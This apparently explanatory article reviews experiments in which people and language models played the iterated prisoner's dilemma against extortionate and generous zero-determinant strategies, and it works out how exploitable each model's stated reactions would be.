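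The agent learns more from the next round. If it cooperated while its partner defected, a tit-for-tat partner defects again only by accident, 10% of the time, while an extortioner defects again 36% of the time. Two defections in a row raise the odds that the partner is an extortioner to about 7.5 to one. Against an extortioner, an agent that always tries to cooperate would need about 30 rounds on average to reach odds of 20 to one, even if it knew exactly how both candidates play. That is too slow for a ten-round match, and the extortioner exploits it while the agent gathers evidence.

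Waiting for a second defection isn't safe either, since an opponent can exploit tit-for-two-tats by alternating its moves.

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* treats this as a conflict between being a partner, which requires forgiving accidental defections, and being a rival, which requires punishing deliberate ones. When errors are rare, no deterministic strategy with one round of memory, including tit-for-tat, can both restore cooperation with its own copy and guarantee that it doesn't fall behind its opponent. Only eight of the 65,536 deterministic strategies with two rounds of memory can do both. About seven trillion of those with three rounds can, which is less than one in a million of the total.

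CAPRI, one of the three-round strategies, doesn't try to infer intentions. It expects a player that defects by mistake to accept one punishment:

1. Cooperate while both players are cooperating.
2. After defecting by mistake, cooperate while the other player punishes.
3. If the other player defects from mutual cooperation, defect once, then return to cooperation if it accepted the punishment.
4. Return to cooperation if either player cooperates after a run of mutual defection.
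5. Defect in all other cases.

When one CAPRI player defects by mistake against another, it earns 5 points in that round and 0 in the next, and then both cooperate again. Each player scores 5 points over the two rounds instead of 6. If the opponent defects again instead of accepting the punishment, CAPRI follows its fifth rule. Because of that rule, CAPRI cooperates after only 14 of the 64 three-round histories, but two copies still cooperate almost all the time when errors are rare.

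CAPRI's guarantees apply in the limit of very rare errors, and an error rate of 10% is far from that limit. At that rate, two players get through three rounds without an error only 53% of the time. A second error will often interrupt the recovery from the first and produce one of the 50 histories after which CAPRI defects.

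## How people and language models played against extortionate opponents

Miyagawa and colleagues proved that a player who keeps improving its own payoff against an extortioner ends up cooperating fully. In experiments so far, people mostly resisted extortion when the match was short or when they didn't know their opponent was a machine, and largely gave in when the match was long and they knew. In 2026, researchers tested language models against the same programs that people had faced, so the human results can serve as a benchmark.

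### People against four programs

In late 2013, Hilbe and colleagues had 60 students in Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The students knew there would be many rounds but not how many, and nobody told them their opponent was a program. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents, so 10 cents corresponded to one point in the standard game.

Two of the programs were extortioners and two were generous ZD players. The next table gives each program's probability of cooperating after each outcome, with the program's own action listed first. The last two columns show what a person would average in a long match.

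| Program | χ | First round | cc | cd | dc | dd | Person always cooperates | Person always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 3 | 0 | 0.692 | 0 | 0.538 | 0 | 1.91 | 1.00 |
| Mild extortion | 1.5 | 0 | 0.857 | 0 | 0.786 | 0 | 2.54 | 1.00 |
| Mild generosity | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.077 | 1 | 0.154 | 3.00 | 1.57 |
| Strong generosity | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.364 | 3.00 | 2.23 |

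Full cooperation is the best long-run reply to all four programs, and the incentive to cooperate is about the same for extortionate and generous programs of the same strength. A person who switches from full defection to full cooperation gains 0.91 points per round against the strong extortioner and 0.77 against the strongly generous program. The gains are 1.54 against the mild extortioner and 1.43 against the mildly generous program.

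The students nevertheless cooperated in only 34.2% of rounds against the extortioners, compared with 67.7% against the generous programs. Their cooperation rate against the generous programs rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten. Against the extortioners, it went from 30% to 40%, a change that was not statistically significant. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing an extortioner never cooperated, as did only one of the 30 facing a generous program.

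The strong extortioner averaged 1.92 points per round and its partners about 1.28. It outscored them, as the theory requires, but mutual cooperation would have earned it over a point more per round. The mild extortioner averaged 2.08. Both generous programs did better, at 2.35 and 2.37, even though their partners outscored them.

Hilbe and colleagues thought it unlikely that the students had lacked the time to learn that cooperating would earn them more, because the generous programs were just as complicated and drew much more cooperation. More than half of the students said afterwards that a concern for equality had affected their decisions. McAvoy and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that purely selfish learning could not explain how people played when earning more meant accepting an unfair split.

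Another piece of evidence for this view is weaker than it looks. When a student playing the strong extortioner cooperated 10 percentage points less, the student lost 0.11 points per round and the program lost 0.29. Hilbe and colleagues call this costly punishment and note that the ratio of the losses, about 2.6, is typical of punishment experiments. But the program enforces a ratio of about 3 on any partner who cooperates less, whether out of anger, caution or confusion, so the ratio doesn't show why people refused to cooperate.

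Ordinary reciprocity could also explain much of the difference. The students cooperated 81.1% of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. In a long match, a player who followed these two probabilities against every program would cooperate in about 37% of rounds with the extortioners and 63% with the generous programs, which is close to what the students did. Most of the gap therefore appears even if people react the same way to every opponent, because extortioners defect more and so receive more defection. Fairness may still be why people reciprocate, but they need not have recognised that anyone was extorting them.

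### Long matches against a known machine

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) used the strong extortioner and the strongly generous program, but changed the experiment by varying the match length (60 or 500 rounds) and whether people knew they were playing a computer. After round 60 or 500, each further round had a 10% chance of ending the match, so nobody could plan for a last round. Each of the eight conditions had 32 students.

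The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when people played 500 rounds and knew their opponent was a machine. In those matches it averaged 2.94 points per round, and the generous program averaged 2.26. When people knew they faced a machine but played only 60 rounds, the two programs' scores did not differ significantly. When people didn't know, the generous program earned more at both lengths, and people's cooperation with the extortionate program declined over the 500 rounds.

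In the successful condition, people cooperated in 68.4% of rounds with the extortioner and 64.5% with the generous program, a difference well within chance. But the payoff lines the programs enforced imply that people averaged about 1.65 points per round against the extortioner and 2.75 against the generous program. It would have been impossible to tell from the human cooperation rates alone which group was being extorted.

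Mutual cooperation is a harder standard for extortion to beat than generosity, which is the comparison in the paper's title. Over the whole match, the extortioners averaged 2.94 points per round, slightly below the 3 points they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Half of the 32 extortioners exceeded 3, and in the last 60 rounds the average reached 3.13, significantly above 3. By then people had learned to cooperate more with the extortioner. Their cooperation rate rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100, although some people never increased their cooperation.

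Wang and colleagues found that people who knew they were playing a computer program were more willing to cooperate after it had defected. They suggest that people demand less fairness from a computer. The reason could also be strategic, because these participants were told that the program was fixed, so they had no reason to hold out for better terms. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. That would take a condition in which people play a human who has committed to a fixed strategy, which Wang and colleagues list as an open question.

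### When people do the extorting

In both of these experiments, the extortioner was a program with a fixed strategy. Becks and Milinski (2019), in *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, had 102 students play each other in pairs for 49 rounds, without telling them how many rounds there would be. In the 15 control pairs, neither player could earn a bonus. In another 18 pairs, one randomly chosen player could earn an extra €10 by making at least 10% more than the partner. In the last 18 pairs, either player could earn this bonus.

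| Condition | Players' cooperation rate | Points per round, without bonus | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No €10 bonus | 55% | 2.31 | 24% |
| Bonus for one player | 35% | 1.89 | 46% |
| Bonus for either player | 35% | 1.90 | 45% |

The €10 bonus is worth about 2 points per round over 49 rounds, more than the average player in the bonus conditions earned from the game itself. Ten of the 18 players with a private claim to the bonus won it. Their partners often defected in response, which should have pushed an ordinary extortioner towards fairer terms, but these players did not offer them. In the pairs with one eligible player, those who played like extortioners reciprocated cooperation less often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. They earned less from the game than players in the control group's generous pairs, and earned more overall only because of the bonus.

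The bonus explains this stubbornness well, since it pays for the gap between the two scores, which an agreement to cooperate would close. The evidence that these players used ZD extortion is weaker. Becks and Milinski selected them after the match, partly because they had earned at least 10% more than their partners, and then tested whether their payoffs looked extortionate, which made a positive result more likely. Becks and Milinski concede that the behaviour is not strictly extortion in Press and Dyson's sense.

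Unequal power can have a similar effect. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), some players had the power to replace a co-player. Thirteen of these 29 players behaved extortionately. They cooperated in 37% of rounds, while their co-players cooperated in 59%. They earned 27.1 cents per round and their co-players earned 16.1, while the powerful players who did not extort earned 22.1. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* found that people tried to extort each other in several games but succeeded only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium; in the other games, their attempts only ended cooperation.

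The experiments disagree about whether extortion is profitable mainly because they differ in how much a partner can achieve by refusing to cooperate. A student facing an unidentified opponent for 60 rounds might hope to change its behaviour by refusing. Refusal achieves nothing against a fixed program, and a player who refuses may lose their place in the game if the opponent can replace them. Against an opponent with a large outside bonus, refusal greatly reduces the player's own payoff and probably doesn't hurt the opponent enough to change its behaviour.

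### Language models against the same programs

In *SODE* (Social Dynamics Evaluation), which also covers reputation and group play, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had five language models play against the four programs from the 2013 experiment, with the same probabilities and the standard payoffs. All five models are small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Two are instruction-tuned models, trained to follow requests. The other three are reasoning models, also trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

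Each model played 50 matches of 30 rounds against each program. The prompt included the payoffs, the history of the current match and an instruction to maximise the model's total score by choosing between the letters C and D. It also gave the exact number of rounds, which the human participants did not know. The models had no memory of earlier matches, so they never had more than 30 rounds of experience, far fewer than the 500 after which people gave in.

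Jung and colleagues report two measures. The first, which they call regime discrimination, is the model's cooperation rate with the two generous programs minus its rate with the two extortioners. The second, the drop in cooperation after exploitation, is the model's cooperation rate after mutual cooperation minus its rate after a round in which it cooperated and the program defected.

The table adds some reference points. The figures for tit-for-tat and always cooperate are calculated for the same four programs over 30 rounds.

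| Player | Generous minus extortionate | Drop after exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | +0.53 | +0.93 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, reasoning | +0.33 | +0.47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, reasoning | +0.02 | +0.09 |
| *Average of reasoning models* | +0.29 | +0.49 |
| gemma-3-12b-it, instruction-tuned | +0.07 | +0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, instruction-tuned | −0.12 | −0.28 |
| *Average of instruction-tuned models* | −0.03 | −0.07 |
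| Tit-for-tat | +0.89 | +1.00 |
| Always cooperate | 0 | 0 |
| People, 60 rounds (Hilbe and colleagues) | +0.34 | |
| People, 500 rounds, known machine (Wang and colleagues) | −0.04 | |

On average, the reasoning models distinguished between the two kinds of opponent about as much as the students in the 60-round experiment did. But the models varied widely, with Qwen3-8B distinguishing strongly and Olmo hardly at all. The average for the instruction-tuned models is even less informative, because it combines two models whose scores have opposite signs.

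A model can score positively without recognising extortion. Tit-for-tat scores +0.89 by copying its opponent's last move. It soon ends up in mutual defection with both extortioners but cooperates throughout with the generous programs.

Qwen3-8B's drop of 0.93 means that it cooperated at least 93% of the time after mutual cooperation and at most 7% of the time after being exploited. This is close to tit-for-tat, but its first score is much lower. It probably defected on generous opponents without provocation, so mutual cooperation often failed to start. Its written reasoning supports this. In one example, the model gave its opponent a fixed probability p of cooperating, then compared an expected 3p points for cooperating with 4p + 1 for defecting, which is higher for every p. The calculation leaves out how the model's own move affects the opponent's next one, which is the only reason to cooperate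 with any of the four programs.

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* describes a related failure in the 14-billion-parameter version of the DeepSeek model. As mutual defections accumulated in a match against tit-for-tat, the model increasingly mistook its opponent for one that always defects, and it grew more confident whether or not it was right. In almost 95% of the rounds in which it misidentified its opponent, it had considered the correct type earlier in its reasoning. An extortioner would be at least as easy to mistake for an opponent that always defects, since it never cooperates after mutual defection.

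### What a score near zero means

A model that cooperates with everyone and a model that defects against everyone both score zero on the first measure. Jung and colleagues believe that the instruction-tuned models cooperated with everyone, which they call passive compliance. As evidence, they report that these models' results against the generous programs clustered near mutual cooperation. If the models cooperated at similar rates against the extortioners, they must have cooperated often with them too.

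These models did not cooperate unconditionally. Llama's drop of −0.28 means that it cooperated 28 percentage points more often after being exploited than after mutual cooperation, so it cooperated at most 72% of the time after mutual cooperation and at least 28% of the time after being exploited. Other results in the study also fit poorly with passive compliance. In a small set of one-round games with no information about the opponent, the instruction-tuned models cooperated 20% of the time and the reasoning models 60%. In groups of five copies of the same model, Jung and colleagues told two of the copies to keep cooperating despite occasional defections. The remaining Llama agents then cooperated 12 percentage points less than in groups without such cooperators, and the remaining gemma agents 9 points less, whereas the Qwen agents cooperated 14 points more.

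Olmo's two scores are not enough to determine how it played. Jung and colleagues say the reasoning models as a group ended near mutual defection with extortioners. If that holds for Olmo, it mostly defected against everyone, but a model that cooperated about equally often with everyone could have produced the same scores.

Another problem with treating zero as a failure is that a model playing optimally would score zero. The models' instructions were to maximise their total score. Working backwards from round 30 shows that the best reply to each of the four programs is to cooperate in the first 29 rounds and defect in the last. A model that did this would cooperate in 97% of rounds with both extortionate and generous opponents. The people in the 500-round experiment scored −0.04, almost the same as the instruction-tuned average, after many of them had learned that cooperating earned them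 more. The rise in their cooperation over the match distinguishes them from an agent that merely ignores its opponent.

Whether the instruction-tuned models did badly against the extortioners therefore depends on which of the four measures of exploitability is used. Jung and colleagues observe that these models' scores fell further behind the program's than the reasoning models' did. On an extortioner's line, however, a player who falls further behind also earns more. Over 30 rounds, scores can deviate from the line by up to 0.43 points per round with these programs. Apart from that deviation, the instruction-tuned models must have had higher payoffs and lower regret than the reasoning models, so they were better at the task in the prompt against these fixed opponents, even though they were easier to extort.

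Some of the scores are also too small to interpret. The first measure compares 100 matches against generous programs with 100 against extortioners. If a model tended to either cooperate or defect throughout a match, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 0.07. Gemma's +0.07 and Olmo's +0.02 would then be indistinguishable from zero, and even Llama's −0.12 would be uncertain. Qwen's and DeepSeek's scores are large enough to differ from zero even with that much error.

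### A reminder about the total score

Jung and colleagues suspected that the reasoning models were focusing too much on the current round, so they added a sentence to the prompt saying that the strategy with the best immediate payoff may not earn the most over the whole game. They tested this on one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, and one instruction-tuned model, Llama. Their summary table lists the results next to the averages for the two groups, but it would be fairer to compare each model's result with its own score without the added sentence.

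| | Group average, no reminder | Same model, no reminder | Same model, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, generous minus extortionate | +0.29 | +0.53 | +0.80 |
| Qwen3-8B, drop after exploitation | +0.49 | +0.93 | +0.91 |
| Llama, generous minus extortionate | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Llama, drop after exploitation | −0.07 | −0.28 | −0.18 |

Measured against the group average, the reminder appears to almost triple the reasoning models' first score and nearly double their second. But Qwen's own first score rose by about half, and its second barely changed. Both of Llama's scores moved slightly towards zero, although the group comparison suggests that the reminder pushed them further below it.

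Qwen improved with the reminder because it cooperated steadily with the generous programs. Its cooperation with extortioners collapsed quickly with or without the reminder. A player that had fully absorbed the reminder would have cooperated with extortioners too, since that also earns the highest total against them. The reminder brought Qwen close to tit-for-tat's score of +0.89. Playing this way makes Qwen a better partner for generous opponents and leaves extortioners little to gain, but it still gives up points that a patient maximiser would collect.

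Testing one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model is not enough to show that reasoning models in general respond to such a reminder. Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides whether they reason before answering, including who developed them.

### Evidence on larger models

A limited search found no test of late-2026 frontier models against extortionate ZD opponents, though several studies ran similar tests with other opponents. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* entered OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models in tournaments with ten classic strategies, none of them an extortioner. Even when the chance of a match ending after each round was set lowest, matches averaged about nine rounds, far fewer than people needed to learn how an extortioner behaves.

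*Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) used 240 classical strategies and matches of 50 rounds or of random length, but reported no separate results for extortion. It also measured how many rounds players took to adjust when an opponent changed strategy during a match. The best model took 3.7 rounds and the ten human participants took 5.4, although another passage in the paper describes the models as slower than people. A sudden switch from cooperation to defection is much easier to notice than the steady bias in an extortionate opponent's random choices.

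The closest evidence comes from *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), a study of 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. The frontier models played ten-round games against opponents with fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, Grim and always defect, with one trial per combination. Affonso measured how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated or defected, pooling the results over several kinds of cooperation game.

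| Model | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

The Claude and Gemini models in the table cooperated after a defection far less often than the students in the 2013 experiment, who did so 22% of the time. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, as the smaller LLaMA model did in SODE. It still defected most of the time, which is another reason not to read a negative drop as a sign of general compliance.

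These rates can't show how the models would fare against an extortioner, because they combine cases where the model cooperated and was exploited with cases where both players defected. Against an extortioner, mutual defection continues until the other player cooperates alone. How well extortion works then depends on how often the model cooperates after mutual defection, which can't be determined from a single rate for all defections.

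## What a language model's reactions to each outcome imply against an extortioner

Pal and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B cooperate after mutual defection and, separately, how often they cooperate after being exploited. They did not play the models against an extortioner, but we can calculate from their figures how each model would fare against one in an endless match if it kept to its stated reactions. Extortion would not be profitable against any of the five, but adding one sentence to the prompt would make it profitable against most of them.

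### One calculation in full

Claude's answers match the Forgiver strategy, which defects only after being exploited. The opponent is the extortioner with χ = 3 and φ = 1/26. In the outcomes below, the model's action comes first.

| Last round | Forgiver's next move | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| cc | Cooperate | 11/13 |
| cd | Defect | 7/26 |
| dc | Cooperate | 1/2 |
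| dd | Cooperate | 0 |

Let b be the share of rounds that end in cd. Forgiver defects after every cd and at no other time, so every dc and dd comes right after a cd. The extortioner cooperates in 7/26 of the rounds that follow a cd, so the share of dc is 7b/26 and the share of dd is 19b/26.

A run of mutual cooperation can start only after dc, with probability 1/2, and ends with probability 2/13 in each round. In the long run as many runs start as end, so 2/13 of the cc share equals half of the dc share, which is 7b/26. The cc share is therefore 7b/8. The four shares add up to 23b/8, which must equal 1, so b = 8/23.

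The match therefore consists of 30.4% cc, 34.8% cd, 9.4% dc and 25.4% dd. Forgiver averages 3 × 0.304 + 5 × 0.094 + 0.254 = 1.64 points per round, and the extortioner averages 3 × 0.304 + 5 × 0.348 + 0.254 = 2.91. Their gains above 1 are 0.64 and 1.91, which is the 1-to-3 ratio the extortioner enforces.

### All five models against the extortioner

The same method gives the results for the other models. The second column lists how many times out of 50 each model cooperated after cc, cd, dc and dd.

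| Model | Cooperative answers | Closest known strategy | Model's cooperation rate | Model's payoff | Extortioner's payoff | Gain from extorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50, 0, 50, 50 | Forgiver | 65% | 1.64 | 2.91 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50, 13, 49, 28 | Generous tit-for-tat | 64% | 1.61 | 2.83 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 | 50, 0, 27, 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift | 58% | 1.59 | 2.76 | −0.24 |
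| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50, 0, 1, 21 | Win-stay lose-shift | 26% | 1.30 | 1.90 | −1.10 |
| GPT-4o | 50, 0, 0, 0 | Grim | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |

In an endless match against its own copy, each of these strategies ends up cooperating 100% of the time. Against the extortioner, their cooperation rates range from 0% to 65%, mainly because they respond differently to mutual defection, after which the extortioner never cooperates. Claude and GPT-5 always cooperate after mutual defection, GPT-4o never does, and Gemini does 42% of the time. This is why Gemini earns less than pure win-stay lose-shift, which gets 1.45 points while the extortioner gets 2.36.

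The extortioner outscores four of the models and ends up in permanent mutual defection with the fifth, but it never reaches the 3 points it would have earned from mutual cooperation. This agrees with Pal and colleagues' finding that all five models are partner strategies in the endless game, so no opponent can average more than 3 against them.

Claude's and GPT-5's strategies qualify only as mild partners, because a player who always defects averages exactly 3 against them, as it does against win-stay lose-shift. The other three strategies pass the stricter test.

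Fifty answers also leave some doubt about the true probabilities. Suppose an agent plays like Forgiver but cooperates with probability q after being exploited. The extortioner then averages (869 + 197q)/(299 − 13q), which exceeds 3 once q is above about 12%. Claude's zero out of 50 is compatible with a true q of up to 7%. At 7%, the extortioner would still average less than 3, at 2.96, but Claude would no longer be a partner, because a player who always defects would average 3.07 against it.

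It is also uncertain whether Llama passes the partner test. It cooperated in 13 of 50 answers after being exploited and would have failed at 18, but the statistical interval around its result extends to 20.

Pal and colleagues also ran round-robin tournaments among the five models' strategies, and Claude's came first in 12 of 15. We can learn little about exploitation from these tournaments, because the entrants mostly cooperated with each other. In the tournament based on the answers above, with a 1% chance of stopping after each round, the top three totals were all between 14.97 and 14.98 out of about 15. If the extortioner had entered, it would have totaled about 12.4 points from the five models and its own copy, compared with roughly 16 for each model. That fits Shulman's account of why extortioners lose tournaments.

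### When the match can end

With a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies are still Nash equilibria, meaning that no opponent earns more against them than their own copy does. The other three fail by very little. Claude's and GPT-5's fail because, as with win-stay lose-shift, a player who always defects against them alternates between 5 points and 1, starting with 5. This player averages 3.01 points per round at a 1% stopping chance and 3.67 at 50%.

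Gemini's strategy fails for a different reason. Gemini opened with defection in nine of 50 answers, so two copies of its strategy lose some points at the start and average 2.96 against each other, less than the 2.98 that Claude's strategy averages against Gemini's.

An extortioner can gain from the same weakness, but only slightly. In games that last ten rounds on average, a χ = 3 extortioner that opens with defection and uses the probabilities (1, 0.75, 0.19, 0) averages 3.01 against Forgiver. Always defecting scores higher, so plain defection is Forgiver's main problem in short games.

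Only some of the models changed strategy when the prompt stated the chance of stopping. Claude kept to Forgiver even at 50%, when games last only two rounds on average. GPT-5 became less willing to cooperate after exploiting the other player and after mutual defection, as it should in theory, but its strategy still wasn't an equilibrium. Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to Grim when the prompt mentioned even a 1% chance of stopping. That switch would cut the endless-match extortioner's payoff from 2.83 to 1.

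The results for the other two models are less clear because the supplementary tables are inconsistent. For GPT-4o at a 1% stopping chance, one table lists 17 cooperative answers out of 50 (34%) after mutual defection, while another gives a cooperation rate of 82%.

The guarantee also depends on the payoffs. In another set of prompts, each player got 10 points for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection. A player who defected on a cooperator got 10 + x, and the cooperator got 0. A player who always defects against Forgiver averages 5 + x points per round, which is more than the 10 from mutual cooperation when x is above 5. Claude still answered with Forgiver for every x up to 9. At x = 9, the defector would average 14 points per round and Claude 4.5.

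### How one sentence changes the result

Pal and colleagues repeated the original experiment with nine different sentences added to the prompt. The next table shows what the χ = 3 extortioner would average against each model in an endless match, calculated from their counts. Extortion is worthwhile wherever the average is above 3.

| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
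| None | 2.91 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 2.76 | 2.83 |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.49 | 1.00 |
| "Play like a pro." | 2.47 | 1.89 | 1.35 | 2.66 | 1.00 |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | 2.91 | 3.69 | 2.95 | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | 2.91 | 3.56 | 3.32 | 2.91 | 2.86 |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | 3.73 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.39 | 2.97 |
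| "Be a saint." | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 3.73 | 2.90 |

The instruction "Be a saint" made every model except Llama cooperate unconditionally, which is the behavior that earns an extortioner its highest score. Telling Claude and GPT-4o not to exploit others had the same effect, although a model can follow that instruction without letting others exploit it.

The four cooperative sentences, in the last four rows, make 20 combinations with the five models. In all 20, the model always cooperated in its answers about the first round and about what to do after mutual cooperation, so it would cooperate 100% of the time with its own copy. Extortion is worthwhile in ten of the combinations but not in the other ten. Almost all of the difference comes from how often the model cooperates after being exploited, a situation that never arises when two copies play each other.

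By contrast, all five models nearly always defected when told to exploit the other agent as much as possible. Claude defected in all 250 answers when told to maximise its own points, while Gemini and GPT-4o cooperated only occasionally, after mutual cooperation. Defecting protects these three models from extortion but does not maximise their points. They would earn 1 point per round against this extortioner, when they could earn 1.91 by cooperating fully, and 1 instead of 3 against a copy of themselves.

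### Ten rounds with a known end

The models also played real ten-round games, one for each of the 15 possible pairings, including each model with itself. When the prompt specified exactly ten rounds, GPT-5 cooperated for the first nine rounds of every game and defected in the last. The other four models cooperated throughout. GPT-5 therefore beat each of them by 32 points to 27, and scored 28 against itself.

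Defecting in the last round earns more points whatever the other player does, so the other four models lost points by cooperating, and they could have seen this without reasoning backwards. Three of them seemed to understand this when there was only one round. When Pal and colleagues described a single game with no further interaction, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in 50 answers, Gemini cooperated in eight, and Llama cooperated in all 50. Claude and GPT-4o therefore defected in a game described as a single round but cooperated in the last of ten rounds, where the incentive is the same.

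Newer models differ on this too. In Affonso's ten-round games, which also had a stated length, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro never cooperated in the final round, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57% of the time. Affonso suggests that Claude treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that Claude may not apply backward induction to these choices. The 57% covers several cooperation games and includes opponents that always defect, so it is hard to compare with Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record.

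The ten-round games provide a small check on the one-round prompts. Gemini cooperated in the first round of every game, although it had opened with defection in 18% of its one-round answers. If it defected at that rate in the games, all 12 of its openings would be cooperative about 9% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that it behaves differently there. The games don't test the reactions to being exploited, because no model defected before round ten.

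### What changes when the model sees more history

The calculations so far assume that a model reacts only to the latest round. Pal and colleagues also gave the same models prompts describing the last two rounds, with the same payoffs, and the answers can be used to test this assumption. The next table shows what those answers imply for an endless match against the same extortioner.

| Model | One round: model, extortioner | Two rounds: model, extortioner |
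|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.64, 2.91 | 1.51, 2.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.61, 2.83 | 1.78, 3.35 |
| GPT-5 | 1.59, 2.76 | 1.45, 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.30, 1.90 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

When the models see the previous two rounds instead of only one, extorting Llama becomes profitable, while Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini become harder to extort. Claude cooperated again after one round of mutual defection when it saw one round, but only after two when it saw two. This change would lower the average score of a player who always defects against Claude from 3 to 2.33 points per round.

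Llama became more forgiving. If both players had cooperated before Llama was last exploited, it cooperated again in 76% of answers. It stopped cooperating completely only after being exploited twice in a row. Pal and colleagues likewise find that Llama's two-round strategy is not an equilibrium and call it overly cooperative.

If one extra round can change the results this much, a transcript of 40 rounds might change them further. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) varied how much history models could see in matches of up to 500 rounds between copies of the same model. After each round, the match had a 99% chance of continuing. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw only the last round, 36% when it saw five rounds and 21% when it saw 80. A test based on one round of history would have been a very poor guide to how this model behaves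 in a long match.

Most of the other models in the study showed no such decline in this game. Five of the seven, including Llama 3.3 70B, cooperated about 100% of the time at every length from one round to 80. But when two copies of a model never defect, their transcript contains only cooperation, so this result doesn't show how the models would react to a long record of exploitation.

The content of the transcript seems to matter more than its length. In a different game, about trusting another player with money, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the transcript but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested. An extortioner would instead add many defections to the transcript, since it defects in 60% of rounds against Forgiver and in 36% even against a full cooperator. Models that respond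 to the whole record might therefore cooperate with an extortioner less than their one-round answers imply, which would lower both players' payoffs.

*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares two tendencies estimated from actual play by five models. Reciprocity is how much more often a model cooperates after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. Persistence is how much more often a model cooperates after it cooperated itself than after it defected. Persistence was positive and stronger than reciprocity in all five models.

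The one-round answers that Pal and colleagues collected show a different pattern. By the same measures, Claude's reciprocity is 0.5 and its persistence is −0.5, because it cooperates more readily after defecting than after cooperating. Persistence is also negative for GPT-5 and Llama, and it isn't stronger than reciprocity in any of the five models.

The two studies used different models and payoffs. Pooling figures from actual play can also exaggerate persistence, because a model that cooperates throughout some matches and defects throughout others will appear to be repeating its previous move. But if models persist more in play, the calculations against the extortioner could be wrong in either direction. A model that keeps cooperating after being exploited is easier to extort, while one that keeps defecting after mutual defection leaves the extortioner with 1 point.

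Llama 3.3 70B's cooperation rate varied widely between set-ups. When asked what to do after the other player had cooperated in the previous round, it chose to cooperate in 99% of its answers, averaged equally over the cases where it had itself cooperated or defected. It also nearly always cooperated with a copy of itself in the study by Liu and colleagues. In Affonso's games, it cooperated 14% of the time after its opponent had cooperated. The three studies differ in their prompts, opponents and randomness settings, and Affonso pools several games, so the effect of history is only one possible explanation.

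Asking people about their strategies seems to work fairly well. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which the strategies people stated for the repeated prisoner's dilemma resembled those estimated from their round-by-round play. In its own study, participants practised against themselves before stating a strategy, whereas Pal's models answered each prompt without such experience. Jung and colleagues recorded models' reactions in real matches against extortioners, but tested five small models, none of which were Pal's.

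## What studies of cooperative bias in language models measure

Several studies report that language models have a cooperative bias, meaning that the cooperative strategies they write outperform or outlast the aggressive ones. Pal and colleagues asked a model how it would react to being exploited, but the researchers in these studies have it write complete strategies, let the strategies compete in a simulated population, and record which kind takes over. When all kinds start in equal numbers, the aggressive kind rarely wins. This is mostly because cooperative strategies earn so much from each other, so the result is weak evidence of how they would fare against an opponent designed to exploit them.

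### Seventy-five strategies per model

In January 2025, Willis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to each write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. They call these instructions "attitudes" and leave the model to interpret them.

The researchers repeated this with three styles of prompt. The default prompt explains the game and asks for a strategy. The self-refine prompt also has the model criticise its strategy and rewrite it. The scenario prompt describes a situation with the same incentives, such as a trade negotiation, without using game theory terms. The model writes a plan for that situation and then adapts it to the game.

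The 75 strategies from one model and prompt style all play each other in 1,000-round matches, both without errors and with the 10% execution errors described earlier.

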